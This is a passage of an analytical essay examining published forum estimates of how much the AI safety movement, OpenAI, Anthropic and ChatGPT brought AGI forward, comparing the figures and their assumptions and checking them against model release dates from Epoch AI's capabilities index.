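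In a list of beliefs from October 2022, included in the post, Habryka had suggested two ways the movement might have brought AGI closer. He thought that talking about alignment had mainly made more people excited about AGI and keen to race towards it. He also thought that people worried about AGI had made a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it, which he took as a sign that thinking about AGI all day makes someone much better at advancing it than the average AI researcher. He thought it possible, but less likely, that the community simply attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas. In that case, many of them might have done good work in AI without it, and the movement would have moved the date less.

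Sam Altman described Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. That is strong testimony about the decision, but it doesn't show how many months or years Yudkowsky's influence saved, because Altman or someone else might otherwise have started a similar lab a year later. Altman also had other reasons to be interested in AI. In Hagey's account, Thiel's complaint that technology was stagnating helped turn Altman towards "hard tech", including AI, at the start-up investor Y Combinator. Hagey adds that Yudkowsky began as an advocate of speeding up the singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, so some of his influence may date from before he started warning about AI.

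### Who believed in a decade?

The figure of more than a decade began as a commenter's impression of a conversation at an event. The commenter had missed the start of the conversation but thought Habryka put the speed-up at more than ten years. The commenter would have guessed 6 to 48 months, and asked him about it under the post because speeding up AI by a decade would be a much more serious charge against the movement than speeding it up by six months.

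Habryka probably wrote the answer, since the question was for him. He thought an expected speed-up of ten years was "quite extreme" and gave about a 3% chance that people close to the community had brought AGI forward by more than ten years. He did not think AGI was bound to come soon whatever anyone did, so he expected the details of who did what to matter a good deal. Someone else, who wrote that they were very angry about what had happened, put the expected speed-up at around five years but did not explain the estimate.

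A commenter who had helped revive LessWrong after a quiet period was surprised that anyone thought the safety movement had advanced the date by only about five years, and had assumed people meant 10 to 40. Another commenter replied that they saw no case for more than five years unless hardware progress stopped, because computing power would otherwise become so cheap that within a decade someone would try what AI companies were doing in 2023.

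So both the ten-year and forty-year figures were guesses about what other people believed, and nobody in the discussion defended either. The hardware objection is strongest against the forty-year figure. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows about 65,000-fold in forty years. For the movement to have brought the date forward by that long, everyone else would have had to ignore large models while the price of training them fell by the same factor.

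The five-year average is compatible with a 3% chance of more than ten years only if the effect was usually large. If the speed-up averages 15 years in that 3% of cases, it must average about 4.7 years in the other 97%. The high estimates for ChatGPT, by contrast, relied partly on a small chance of a huge effect on the race between companies.

### How a late start could catch up

The commenter who had asked about the decade could not see how to reach that figure, and tried to reconstruct the reasoning. In this reconstruction, people worried about AI help to start companies like DeepMind, which aim at AGI from the beginning, while most firms would pursue narrow tasks with a quicker return. Their example makes it respectable to spend millions of dollars on training a general model, which investors might otherwise dismiss as science fiction. Their demand for better methods and chips then makes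 both arrive sooner.

The commenter accepted that this had shortened timelines by some amount, but thought it had brought forward the start of the race much more than the end. In their view, ordinary commercial uses of AI would eventually have set off the same process without the movement, helped by the graphics cards that gamers were already paying for. The commenter, who had played with fringe AI projects for fun before turning to safety, was almost certain that they and many others would still have noticed the opportunity.

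The commenter doubted that the movement had given the world a ten-year head start. Even if it had, they expected a world without the movement to reach AGI less than four years after ours. That would leave time for one or two more generations of hardware and for the engineering work that has to be done in sequence.

The latecomers start ten years late, so they have to make up more than six years to finish less than four years late. Cheaper chips alone probably wouldn't be enough. In the formula used earlier for OpenAI, with methods doubling in effectiveness every year and chips every two and a half years, a decade without progress on methods delays AGI by 10 × 1 / (1 + 0.4) = 7.1 years. The table assumes the real effort takes 20 years from its start to AGI, and shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

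| What happens without the movement | AGI comes later by |
|---|---|
| Methods stand still for ten years, then improve at the usual pace | 7.1 years |
| Methods stand still for ten years, then improve 1.5 times as fast | 2.6 years |
| Methods improve at half the usual pace for ten years, then at the usual pace | 3.6 years |
| Methods stand still for ten years, and chips improve half as fast throughout | 11.7 years |

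A delay of less than four years therefore requires some other factor. For example, latecomers might find better methods faster, by about a third or more. The commenter thought they would, because many different designs could probably have matched the transformer, and because progress had mostly looked like trying things at random and using whatever designs new hardware made practical. After ten years, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power, so the latecomers could run many more trials. The argument fails if progress consisted largely of insights that each depended on the one before.

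The other possibility is that methods would have kept improving without the movement. Another commenter listed people who would have been working on AI even if LessWrong had never existed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis. With such people in the field, ten years without any progress seems very unlikely. But the list doesn't show that anyone would have paid them to aim at AGI, and Hassabis and Sutskever pursued it at two of the labs that might not have existed without the movement. Another reader thought that many of the biggest advances might never have happened without the movement, and that machine learning engineers would have kept optimising for clicks.

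Somebody also has to pay for the first large model. A training run that cost $16 million at the start of the decade would cost $1 million by the end. The lower cost makes it easier to find a backer, but the backer still has to believe in the idea. Google, for example, could afford a large model long before its leaders agreed to pool their computing power for one.

The last row of the table is the kind of case requested in the reply about hardware. If better chips depend on demand from AI companies, starting ten years earlier could bring AGI forward by more than ten years. Halving the pace of chip improvement from the first year is a harsh assumption, though, because the AI boom can't have paid for improvements made before it began. The catch-up argument is probably right that AGI would be delayed by less than the start was. Its figure of 48 months is less secure, because small changes in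 the assumptions can double it or reduce it to almost nothing.

### Five years against the alignment problem

Even if the safety movement sped up AI by several years, the benefits might have justified it. The commenter who made the catch-up argument expected that a world without the movement would have cared even less about safety. In the commenter's view, the movement had lost a few years but gained several leading labs that at least claimed to take the problem seriously. Despite expecting AGI soon, the commenter found it hard to be confident that this was a bad trade.

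The commenter who had helped to revive LessWrong went further, and would not trade the forum's whole history, including its articulation of the alignment problem, for five more years. They remembered a time when it was becoming hard to suggest that OpenAI might be bad for the world or that alignment might not work out, and they felt so much pressure that they could barely think about it with anyone else. They guessed that if people had not written to each other on LessWrong, the world would have put about a hundredth as much direct effort into the alignment problem, though they still considered the outlook dire.

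Asked when the forum had been nearly dead, someone (apparently the same person) named 2016. The forum had 1,303 posts that year, compared with 3,002 in 2011 and 4,538 in 2022. OpenAI's first full year was also 2016, so the forum was quietest when criticism of the new lab might have made the most difference.

If the guess about effort is anywhere near right, five extra years would not make up for losing the movement. Suppose AGI is ten years away with the movement and fifteen without it. At a hundredth of the effort, fifteen years would produce as much alignment work as about eight weeks at the present rate. The movement increases the total amount of alignment work as long as it multiplied the effort by more than 1.5. But this counts all alignment effort as useful, and it ignores anything governments and the public might do with the five extra years. It also assumes that nobody else would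 have warned of the danger as AI became more impressive.

The offer is also artificial because it treats LessWrong and the labs as a package. People could have described the alignment problem without helping to start DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The comparison may be a reason to be glad the movement existed, but it doesn't justify the particular decisions that sped AI up. How much those decisions matter also depends on how dangerous AI is. One reader, who had cut their own estimate of the chance of disaster from 80% to between 1% and 10%, called the movement's impact positive and massive.

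### A history without the movement

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes an imaginary history in which Yudkowsky never talked to Hassabis, Altman or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never became worried, and nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. In this history, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. The essay then traces events forward to see when powerful AI arrives.

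In this world, researchers at Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs lead the field. AlexNet still appears, but companies buy graphics chips and build data centres for AI years later. The transformer comes out of work on machine translation, and nobody describes it as a step towards general intelligence. The first large language models, roughly between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in ability, appear as obscure services that cloud companies rent to other businesses. Training on human preferences seems too expensive, so the models stay crude and customers learn to work around their faults.

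The public discovers language models in the spring of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared in our world. Hobbyists then find that much larger models trained on stolen data work much better, and the big companies quietly copy them. Soon a model the size of GPT-4 costs several million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more. By the beginning of 2027, companies are spending billions to train GPT-6-level models on then-current hardware and deploying them internally. By the end of the story, this world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years. People have by then handed much of their infrastructure to systems that nobody has made safe.

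The implied speed-up is therefore about two and a half years for language models in public use and close to zero for the most dangerous systems. The story is explicitly not offered as evidence. It is meant as a warning against the equally fictional default assumption that without the movement, everyone would have had a slower timeline and more time to work on safety.

A written-out history, unlike a single number, lets a reader see what the author has removed, who takes over the missing work and which step makes up the lost time. In this history, most of the catching up comes from cheap computing power, some of which depends on an event the author added. During the pandemic, the Dutch company ASML licenses its technology for printing the most advanced chips to several other firms, which ends a monopoly that limits chip production in our world. The essay ties this licensing only loosely to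 the absence of the safety movement. Without the licensing, companies would have fewer chips when they finally wanted to build large models, and AGI would come later.

The fall in costs also needs explaining. If "several million dollars" means $5 million, training a model the size of GPT-4 has become 20 times cheaper. Chips whose performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years would make it only four times cheaper in five years. More competition among chip makers could explain part of the remaining fivefold drop, but better methods would have to explain the rest, and fewer people have been looking for them. The story can't establish that these gains would come fast enough.

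The story also removes more than the safety movement. Hinton and Russell might have become worried without ever hearing of LessWrong, and their warnings would have made the world less oblivious than the one in the story. Leaving out their warnings affects how badly the story ends more than it affects when AGI arrives.

### If the three labs stopped now

In a later LessWrong discussion about whether Anthropic should stop on its own, a commenter thought it plausible that timelines would lengthen by 5 to 10 years if Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all stopped. They saw no strong evidence that anyone else was pursuing AGI nearly as effectively. In their view, many start-ups were not seriously trying, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were largely following the leaders, and Meta was pursuing a dead end. This assessment of the competition reflects the field at the time of the comment, so it needs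 rechecking whenever a new competitor appears.

The commenter's main example was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Many people had been thinking about and experimenting with similar methods, but everyone put vast resources into the idea only after OpenAI released a striking demonstration. Another participant added that breakthroughs often came from a handful of people whose approach was unpopular until it worked. This participant doubted that someone else would have had the idea for GPT a month later if Alec Radford had decided not to pursue it.

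The 5 to 10 years estimates how much stopping these labs today would delay AGI, which is different from how far they have already brought it forward. If they stopped, everyone would keep what the labs have already published and demonstrated. DeepSeek would still know that reasoning models work, and investors would still know that chatbots make money. If the labs had never existed, rivals might have had to discover both for themselves. The o1 example is therefore better evidence of how far the labs have advanced AGI than of how much stopping them now would delay it.

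Stopping now could also cause a longer delay than never having started, because the labs are a much larger part of the field than they were in their early years and a sudden stop would give rivals no time to prepare. By the formula for a lab's share of progress, if AGI is three years away, a delay of 5 to 10 years requires that 63% to 77% of all remaining progress would not happen without the three labs. If AGI is ten years away, the figure is 33% to 50%. The commenter thought the extra time would help most if AGI was coming very soon, but that is also when the estimate requires the three labs' share of progress to be largest.

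A large part of the uncertainty is about what the labs' employees would do next. In related comments, one person pointed out that unemployed researchers would try to found new companies, but that there might be too many for investors to fund, especially if the shutdown reduced excitement about AI. The companies that did get funding might not be aiming at AGI. The other side answered that belief in AGI was no longer secret, that several venture capitalists and rich people now took it seriously, and that investors had often waited many years for a profit. A lab that closed because its work was too dangerous might also convince governments that AGI was real and worth having.

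One participant compared the labs to the Manhattan Project, which needed talent, money, leadership and a shared vision in one place. If nobody outside the United States had yet realised that nuclear weapons were possible, closing the project might have delayed them for a long time. The participant thought the idea of AGI was even harder to reach independently, because no equations prove that it can work. This argument might have fitted 2010, but it fits a world full of chatbots and AI investors much less well. The participant agreed that restricting hardware supply would have more robust effects than stopping particular labs.

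### Should the movement answer for the labs?

The economist Tyler Cowen saw much less to regret in the same history. On Marginal Revolution he said he would give Habryka's words "a different valence", and he argued that interest in funding AI safety can't be separated from AI progress, because without progress there is no real interest in safety. If he is right, little safety work would have been done before AI became impressive anyway, so losing some of those years did little harm. But Yudkowsky and others were working on the problem in the 2000s, so interest doesn't depend entirely on progress. Cowen's claim is more plausible for large donors and governments.

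Cowen called those who warn of doom the greatest accelerationists because, he argued, the more people talk about doomsday, the more influence over AI national security officials get. In his view, the national security establishment "owns" existential risk in the way that a political party can own an issue. He doubted that this would turn out as the people giving the warnings hoped, and he seems to have expected those officials to be less inclined than regulators in Brussels to hold AI back. This argument has little to do with who founded the labs, and none of the estimates in the Lightcone discussion include the further speed-up that the warnings would cause.

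Members of the movement have continued to argue about its responsibility for the labs, because the answer affects what they should fund next. In a more recent discussion of capacity-building (bringing more people into work on catastrophic risks), one commenter wrote that the three labs were, loosely speaking, results of earlier capacity-building. The commenter wasn't sure the labs should count, but thought that if they do, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

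A defender of capacity-building objected that anyone who blames it for the labs must also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risks. The defender thought that a world without capacity-building, despite its extra years, would have faced the same dangers more blindly and with less time to prepare usefully. Like the participant on Jurkovic's page, the defender also expected new recruits to speed AI up much less than earlier ones had.

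Another participant thought the total effect was plausibly, though not obviously, strongly negative, but agreed that anyone counting the harms broadly should count the benefits just as broadly. The movement has a long public record of worrying about AI and of trying to solve the problem for altruistic reasons. People now turn to it when deciding what to do about AI, and this participant thought that benefit might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

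The same participant thought a single total hid the most important difference, because some capacity-building is predictably very good and some is predictably very bad. When asked how to tell them apart, they offered a rough test: capacity-building is bad if it sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming powerful themselves, and good if it puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on and to be accurate about it.

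The Lightcone offices would have done badly on that test. In the comments on the post about their closure, a reader asked what OpenAI's founding, more than seven years earlier, had to do with closing an office in Berkeley. A co-author replied that a huge part of what the offices did was cause people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

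## Why do the estimates differ so widely?

Most of the published figures come from comments on three LessWrong posts from 2023. Commenters estimated the effect of ChatGPT under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, of OpenAI under *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, and of the whole movement under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. The table lists these figures with those from elsewhere, ordered by how much each counterfactual removes from history, starting with the least.

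| Who | When | Missing from the imagined world | What arrives later | Speed-up | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Later footnote | His own work, 2017–2020 | AGI | A few days | "Wild" guess at his share of progress |
| Christiano | Early 2023 | A 2–5% rise in AI investment for one year | AGI | Under 1 week | Judgement from the size of the rise |
| Christiano | Early 2023 | The same rise, if it lasts | AGI | 1–2 weeks | The same |
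| Christiano | Early 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks | Overall judgement, with little thought |
| Habryka | Early 2023 | ChatGPT, including the race it set off | AGI | 8–16 weeks, later 12–24 | $10 billion of investment, a multiplier and an allowance for the race |
| Karnofsky's critic | 2023 | Anthropic | Transformative AI | 3–5 months | Guess that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out early |
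| Commenter on the grant to OpenAI | 2023 | OpenAI staff with effective altruist or longtermist motives | AGI | 6 months–3 years | No calculation |
| Second commenter under Critch's post | 2023 | OpenAI's releases of 2022–23 | Rival chatbots | About 6 months | Impression of Google and others |
| Essay on Anthropic's founders | 2025 or later | OpenAI's early scaling of GPT | A ChatGPT-like product | At least a few years | History of rivals' reluctance |
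| Commenter under Critch's post | 2023 | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | A ChatGPT-like product | 3–7 years | "Eyeballing" |
| Reader of Alexander's essay | 2023 | OpenAI | Not stated | At most 12 months | No reasons given |
| Commenter on whether Anthropic should stop | 2024 or later | Future work of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind | AGI | 5–10 years | No rival seemed nearly as effective |
| Commenter who questioned Habryka | 2023 | The movement | AGI | 6–48 months | Latecomers would catch up |
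| Angry commenter | 2023 | The movement | AGI | About 5 years on average | No reasons given |
| Another commenter | 2023 | The movement | AGI | At most about 5 years | Cheaper hardware would tempt someone |
| Probably Habryka | 2023 | People close to the community | AGI | 3% chance of over 10 years | Overall judgement |
| Essay with an imaginary history | 2025 or later | The movement and the scientists who gave warnings | Public language models; the most dangerous systems | About 2.5 years; almost none | A written-out story |

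The estimates exclude two large numbers that aren't speed-ups. One is the 10 to 40 years that someone assumed other people believed, and the other is the twelve-year change in Metaculus forecasts.

Habryka was the critic who argued with Christiano about ChatGPT. In the office messages reprinted in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he lists a comment from that argument among his own writing.

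### One product or a whole movement

Christiano and Habryka both estimated how much ChatGPT sped up the arrival of AGI. The middle of Christiano's range is 2.5 weeks, and the middle of Habryka's revised range is 18 weeks, about seven times as long. The five-year estimate for the whole movement is about 14 times Habryka's figure. The difference in scope between one product and the whole movement therefore explains nearly four of the nearly seven doublings between Christiano's 2.5 weeks and the five years, or a little more than half.

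That share is probably too high, because the five-year estimate came from someone else, who may give bigger numbers than Habryka does. Christiano's figures avoid this problem because he estimated several effects himself. They range from a few days for his own work to 1–4 weeks for ChatGPT, but he gave no figure for OpenAI or for the movement.

People also disagree about who belongs to the movement. In the comments on the Lightcone post, one person guessed that 10 to 20% of the alignment field was mainly trying to make alignment research look respectable. Habryka put the share at about 70%, counting money and full-time staff. A third person suspected that they had different groups in mind, for example because Habryka included people at Anthropic who work on making its models more capable, and guessed that this might explain 10 to 30% of the gap. The definition also affects the estimated speed-ups,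 because a movement that includes everyone who builds Claude has far more influence on the date than one that includes only alignment researchers.

The size of an estimate also depends on whether it removes people or the company that employs them. A participant in the RLHF discussion pointed out that ordinary language researchers at Google introduced the transformer, and that Alec Radford's first work on GPT had nothing to do with alignment. If only OpenAI's safety-minded staff were missing, Radford would still have an employer and GPT-1 would still appear. Without OpenAI, he would need another job, and without the whole safety movement, OpenAI might never have existed to hire him. This is one reason someone could estimate that the staff advanced timelines by 6 months to 3 years and that OpenAI advanced them by more.

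### Chatbots and AGI

The 3-to-7-year estimate for OpenAI is for a product like ChatGPT, while most of the other estimates are for AGI. Comparing them requires multiplying the product's delay by the pass-through, the share of that delay that remains when AGI arrives.

| Pass-through | A 3-year delay becomes | A 7-year delay becomes | Who or what would suggest this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 7 years | The commenter's guess that AGI follows language models after a fixed gap |
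| 71% | 2.1 years | 5 years | Methods that double in effectiveness every year, and chips every two and a half years |
| 33–50% | 1–1.5 years | 2.3–3.5 years | Christiano's guess for a year's slowdown of AI in 2023 |
| 20% | 7 months | 17 months | An illustration |
| 0% | Nothing | Nothing | A world where only the price of chips matters |

The choice of endpoint can therefore shrink an estimate fivefold or reduce it to zero, even if everyone agrees about OpenAI's effect on chatbots. It also explains an apparent inconsistency in the table of estimates. One commenter credited OpenAI with 3 to 7 years of acceleration, while another credited the whole movement, which helped to start OpenAI and other companies, with only 6 to 48 months. Both can be right if the pass-through is about 17% at the low ends of the two ranges and 57% at the high ends. The pass-through would have to be even lower if the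 rest of the movement also brought AGI closer.

The commenter who estimated 6 to 48 months assumed a low pass-through, since a ten-year head start that brings AGI less than four years closer implies a pass-through below 40%.

Whether such values are believable depends on what limits progress. If chips double in performance per dollar every two and a half years, and a field that starts late never catches up on methods, a pass-through of 40% requires methods to take almost four years to double in effectiveness, and 20% requires ten years. If methods improve faster than this, the pass-through can still be low, but only if latecomers learn faster than the pioneers did. Cheap chips might make that possible by letting latecomers run many more experiments.

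So the argument over computing power and ideas is largely an argument about the pass-through, and listing it as a separate cause of the spread would count it twice. It does affect the estimates that start from AGI, however. The reader who could see no case for more than five years relied on hardware getting cheaper, which might not have been enough if the missing ingredient had been an idea.

### Who would have done it instead?

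Suppose a lab supplies 30% of all progress towards AGI, which is ten years away. If others would have done nine-tenths of its work anyway, the formula for a lab's share gives a speed-up of just under four months. If they would have done half, the speed-up is 21 months, and if they would have done none of it, more than four years. Two people who agree on what the lab achieved can still give estimates that differ by a factor of 14, as large as the gap between Habryka's figure for ChatGPT and the five years for the movement.

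The commenter who estimated that OpenAI advanced timelines by 3 to 7 years thought hardly anyone else was willing to take its place, while the one who estimated six months assumed that Google had already seen GPT-3. Alexander's reader may also have had replacements in mind, but didn't name any.

Replacements also affect how long a change lasts. If something else would soon have drawn the same attention as ChatGPT, as Christiano thought, most of the extra investment would have come later anyway. If investment grows by half each year and AGI is five years away, a lasting rise adds about 13 times as much money by then as the same percentage rise in the first year alone. Christiano's estimates of one to two weeks and "under a week" differ only in whether the rise lasts, and nobody pressed him on how much less than a week he meant.

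### Races and rare disasters

Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's effect on investment accounted for one to two weeks and that all effects together came to one to four weeks, which leaves at most a few weeks for anything else, such as a race between companies. Habryka's multiplier accounts for 3 to 10 of his original 8 to 16 weeks. The remaining 5 or 6 weeks are mostly his allowance for the race, which makes up between a third and two-thirds of the estimate. Karnofsky's critic gave the race even more weight, tracing nearly all of the three to five months attributed to Anthropic to the pressure it put on OpenAI.

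Habryka was also worried about an effect that his figure may not capture: he expected regulation to be much harder to achieve if both Google and Microsoft were betting heavily on AI. Somebody replied that very large companies have a reason to want regulation, because they can bear costs that would cripple smaller rivals, and that the two might welcome rules that slowed AI while securing their own position. When asked where this had happened, the person gave a list from ChatGPT that included carmakers lobbying for restrictive standards against electric cars and taxi companies lobbying against ride-sharing. These examples are weak support because the carmakers and taxi firms were resisting a technology that threatened their business, whereas Google and Microsoft were trying to sell the new technology. The reply does show that the race could affect the date in either direction, but neither person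 tried to estimate the effect on regulation in weeks.

Race effects are hard to estimate partly because they may be either negligible or huge, so the result depends on whether someone reports an expected value or a median. A 5% chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by two years adds about five weeks to the expected value and hardly anything to the median. Those five weeks would account for nearly all of Habryka's allowance. A 1% chance of a ten-year effect also adds about five weeks, enough to triple Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT.

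The same arithmetic applies to the 3% chance that people close to the community brought AGI forward by more than a decade. Its author offered it as a reason to reject the ten-year figure, but that chance alone adds at least 16 weeks to the movement's expected speed-up, roughly what Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. Christiano, Habryka and the angry commenter all gave expected values. Most of the others gave ranges without explaining whether they meant the middle half of their probability distribution, nearly all of it, or just two plausible guesses.

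### Why the numbers can't be added together

In a hypothetical example, two labs between them could build the first very large language model in 2020. With neither lab, a third company would build it in 2025. The table compares the case where each lab could have built the model alone with the case where it needed both, perhaps because one had the method and the other the computing power.

| Removed from history | Each lab could do it alone | The model needs both labs |
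|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 0 years' delay | 5 years' delay |
| Lab B | 0 years' delay | 5 years' delay |
| Sum of the two separate answers | 0 years | 10 years |
| Both labs together | 5 years' delay | 5 years' delay |

In the first case, studying the labs one at a time would suggest that neither advanced timelines, missing the entire five years. In the second, it would produce a total of ten years instead of five. Real labs probably fit a mixture of the two cases. Google could have replaced some of OpenAI's work, but OpenAI could hardly have trained its largest models without Microsoft's money and machines.

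The estimate of 5 to 10 years for stopping three labs doesn't imply that stopping Anthropic alone would delay AGI by a third as long. If OpenAI and DeepMind would take over most of Anthropic's work, stopping Anthropic might delay AGI by only a month or two, while stopping all three could still delay it by years.

The Shapley value is a standard way of dividing credit so that the shares add up to the total. It is calculated by adding the labs one at a time, measuring how much each contributes when it joins, and averaging the results over every possible order. Each lab gets two and a half years in both columns of the table. This may be a fair way to divide blame, but it would mislead a donor who wants to know what happens if one lab closes, since the effect is zero in one column and five years in the other.

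The published figures also overlap. Habryka's estimate covers only ChatGPT, which is also part of the estimates for OpenAI, for OpenAI's staff, for the movement, and for Anthropic, whose critic thought the company had caused ChatGPT to come out early. The middle values of these five estimates add up to more than twelve years, but the five years for the movement already include the other four. The sum would also mix years of delay to a chatbot with years of delay to AGI.

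### Who made the estimates

About a dozen people produced these estimates. Christiano answered four of the questions in the table, Habryka probably answered two, and everyone else seems to have answered one. Most questions have an answer from only one person, so it is impossible to tell how much of the spread comes from differences between the questions and how much from differences between the people.

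Many of the people also knew each other or moved in the same circles. The Lightcone offices alone had 500 to 600 visitors and members in a year and a half, by the organisers' estimate. Some of what these people wrote in public began in private, including the figure of more than a decade and one of the arguments about OpenAI.

People in such a group can influence each other's numbers without meaning to. The question put to Habryka mentioned both 6 to 48 months and more than a decade, and the next number was five years, which lies between them. This influence may be why the figures for the movement are closer together than the two for ChatGPT, even though the movement's effect is much harder to estimate. The midpoint of 6 to 48 months is a little over two years, and five years is only about twice that.

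Someone in the Lightcone discussion described strong pressure in the Bay Area to adopt certain views and display good judgement, and said the pressure had become harsher as money grew scarce. Habryka wrote that influential people had recently asked him to delete LessWrong posts, or threaten their authors with moderation, over subjects he considered innocuous, such as how OpenAI didn't seem to take alignment very seriously. Requests like these would tend to keep criticism of OpenAI off the forum, and perhaps high estimates of its effect too. But people who are angry about the labs also have more reason than others to write about how much damage the labs did, so it isn't clear which opinions the forum overrepresents.

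Several of those who argued about the numbers had something at stake. Christiano wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* to explain why he still stood behind his own work, which is easier to defend if it sped up timelines by a few days rather than several months. Karnofsky, who thought the figure for Anthropic was too high, ran Open Philanthropy when it recommended the $30 million grant that began its partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the grant, *OpenAI general support* (2017), before it was published. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and discusses his job there in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

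Habryka had incentives to estimate both high and low. Lightcone said in a reply in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* that most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker called SFF and, in 2022, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It also owed Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, about $16 million for a hotel. Accusing the labs of harm meant criticising companies that some of his funders had supported, which makes his high numbers a little more credible. But he was also about to close an office because he feared that the people it served were doing harm, and a high estimate of the speed-up supported that decision. He had raised a similar doubt about himself in October 2022, writing that some of his gloom might come from feeling alienated as his community became more professional, and that people in this position often invent elaborate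 reasons for preferring the old ways.

People also have a motive to give high numbers, because if their own movement brought a catastrophe years closer, then it changed history. That belief is painful, but it is more flattering than the comfortable belief that other people would have done everything anyway. Nobody can tell from a forum comment which feeling was stronger, and motives don't always match the numbers. The person who defended the grant to OpenAI still gave a high estimate of how far the staff advanced timelines, at 6 months to 3 years.

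The managers who decided what Google and Microsoft spent on language models, or investors who turned down early AI companies, might be best placed to judge what would have happened without OpenAI. None of the estimates is known to come from either group, and the estimators cited no survey or formal model of AI progress to support their numbers.

A survey would be most useful if it asked each person about several actors, using the same definition of AGI and the same assumption about what everyone would otherwise have done. Asking more members of the same forums would help less than one might expect. If their errors have an average correlation of 0.5, the average of 12 opinions is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones, and even the average of a thousand would be no more reliable than that.

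## Can the estimates be checked against the record?

Release dates allow a partial check, although nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI or Anthropic. When a lab releases a model better than any before it, the time other companies take to match it is how long the world would have waited without that lab, provided they would have done the same work without its example.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the scores and dates needed to check the estimates. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In July 2026 its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), announced a comparison of how long each record-setting model had led. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. No later model has led for 100 days, and the median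 lead is about seven weeks.

### Leaving one lab out

The time a model held the top place understates how far ahead OpenAI was, because OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook o3-pro after 58 days, but no rival matched o3-pro for 161 days. The table below therefore removes one lab's models from Epoch's list, keeps every other company's releases on their actual dates, and counts the days until another company reached the same score. The calculation is the writer's own, not Epoch's.

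Small differences in score mean little, so the last column gives the range of results when the score a rival needs to count as a match is lowered or raised by two points.

| Missing lab | Its record-setting model | First rival at that level | Days later, at most | Range with a two-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 352–464 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 85–130 |
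| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | 69–98 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | 103 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | 40 | 0–145 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | o1-mini | 84 | 0–84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 | 0–28 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | o3 | 22 | 22 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | GPT-5.2 | 23 | 23–79 |

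Each count is an upper limit on the gap between the labs, because a rival may match a model well before releasing one that beats it. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored more than three points above GPT-5. If Google's models improved steadily between Google's June 2025 release and Gemini 3 Pro, they passed GPT-5 around the start of September, less than four weeks after it came out.

OpenAI's leads remain under the two-point margin, but Anthropic's don't, because for each of its three records an OpenAI model within two points was already available or came out the same day. A fourth Anthropic record depends on the edition of the index. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch's later table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00.

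Ties can matter even more. OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, both score 147.10. If Grok 4 counts as a match, another developer reached o3's level 84 days after OpenAI did. If Grok 4 fell slightly short, it took 216 days, until Gemini 3 Pro.

### Removing several labs at once

The first rival to match GPT-4 came from Anthropic, whose founders had built much of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Anthropic's models probably wouldn't have come out when they did. The first Google model in the index to match GPT-4 was Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, 427 days after GPT-4. Google had released an earlier version that February, two weeks before Claude 3 Opus, but Epoch has no score for it. If that version was already as good as GPT-4, Google caught up within 338 days.

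The next table extends the calculation by removing more labs. It ends with xAI, because Musk also helped to found OpenAI.

| Missing labs | Wait for GPT-4's level | Wait for o1's level | Wait for GPT-5's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 352 days | 98 days | 103 days |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 427 days | 98 days | 103 days |
| The same two and Google | 497 days | 204 days | 194 days |
| The same three and xAI | 497 days | 220 days | 243 days |

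The 497 days end with the release of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared models on a different benchmark, WeirdML, and also found that more than a year passed before this Llama model matched GPT-4's abilities.

By one estimate, OpenAI brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by 3 to 7 years. The longest wait in the table is about 16 months, less than half the low end of that range. This does not refute the estimate, because Meta built Llama when GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 already existed.

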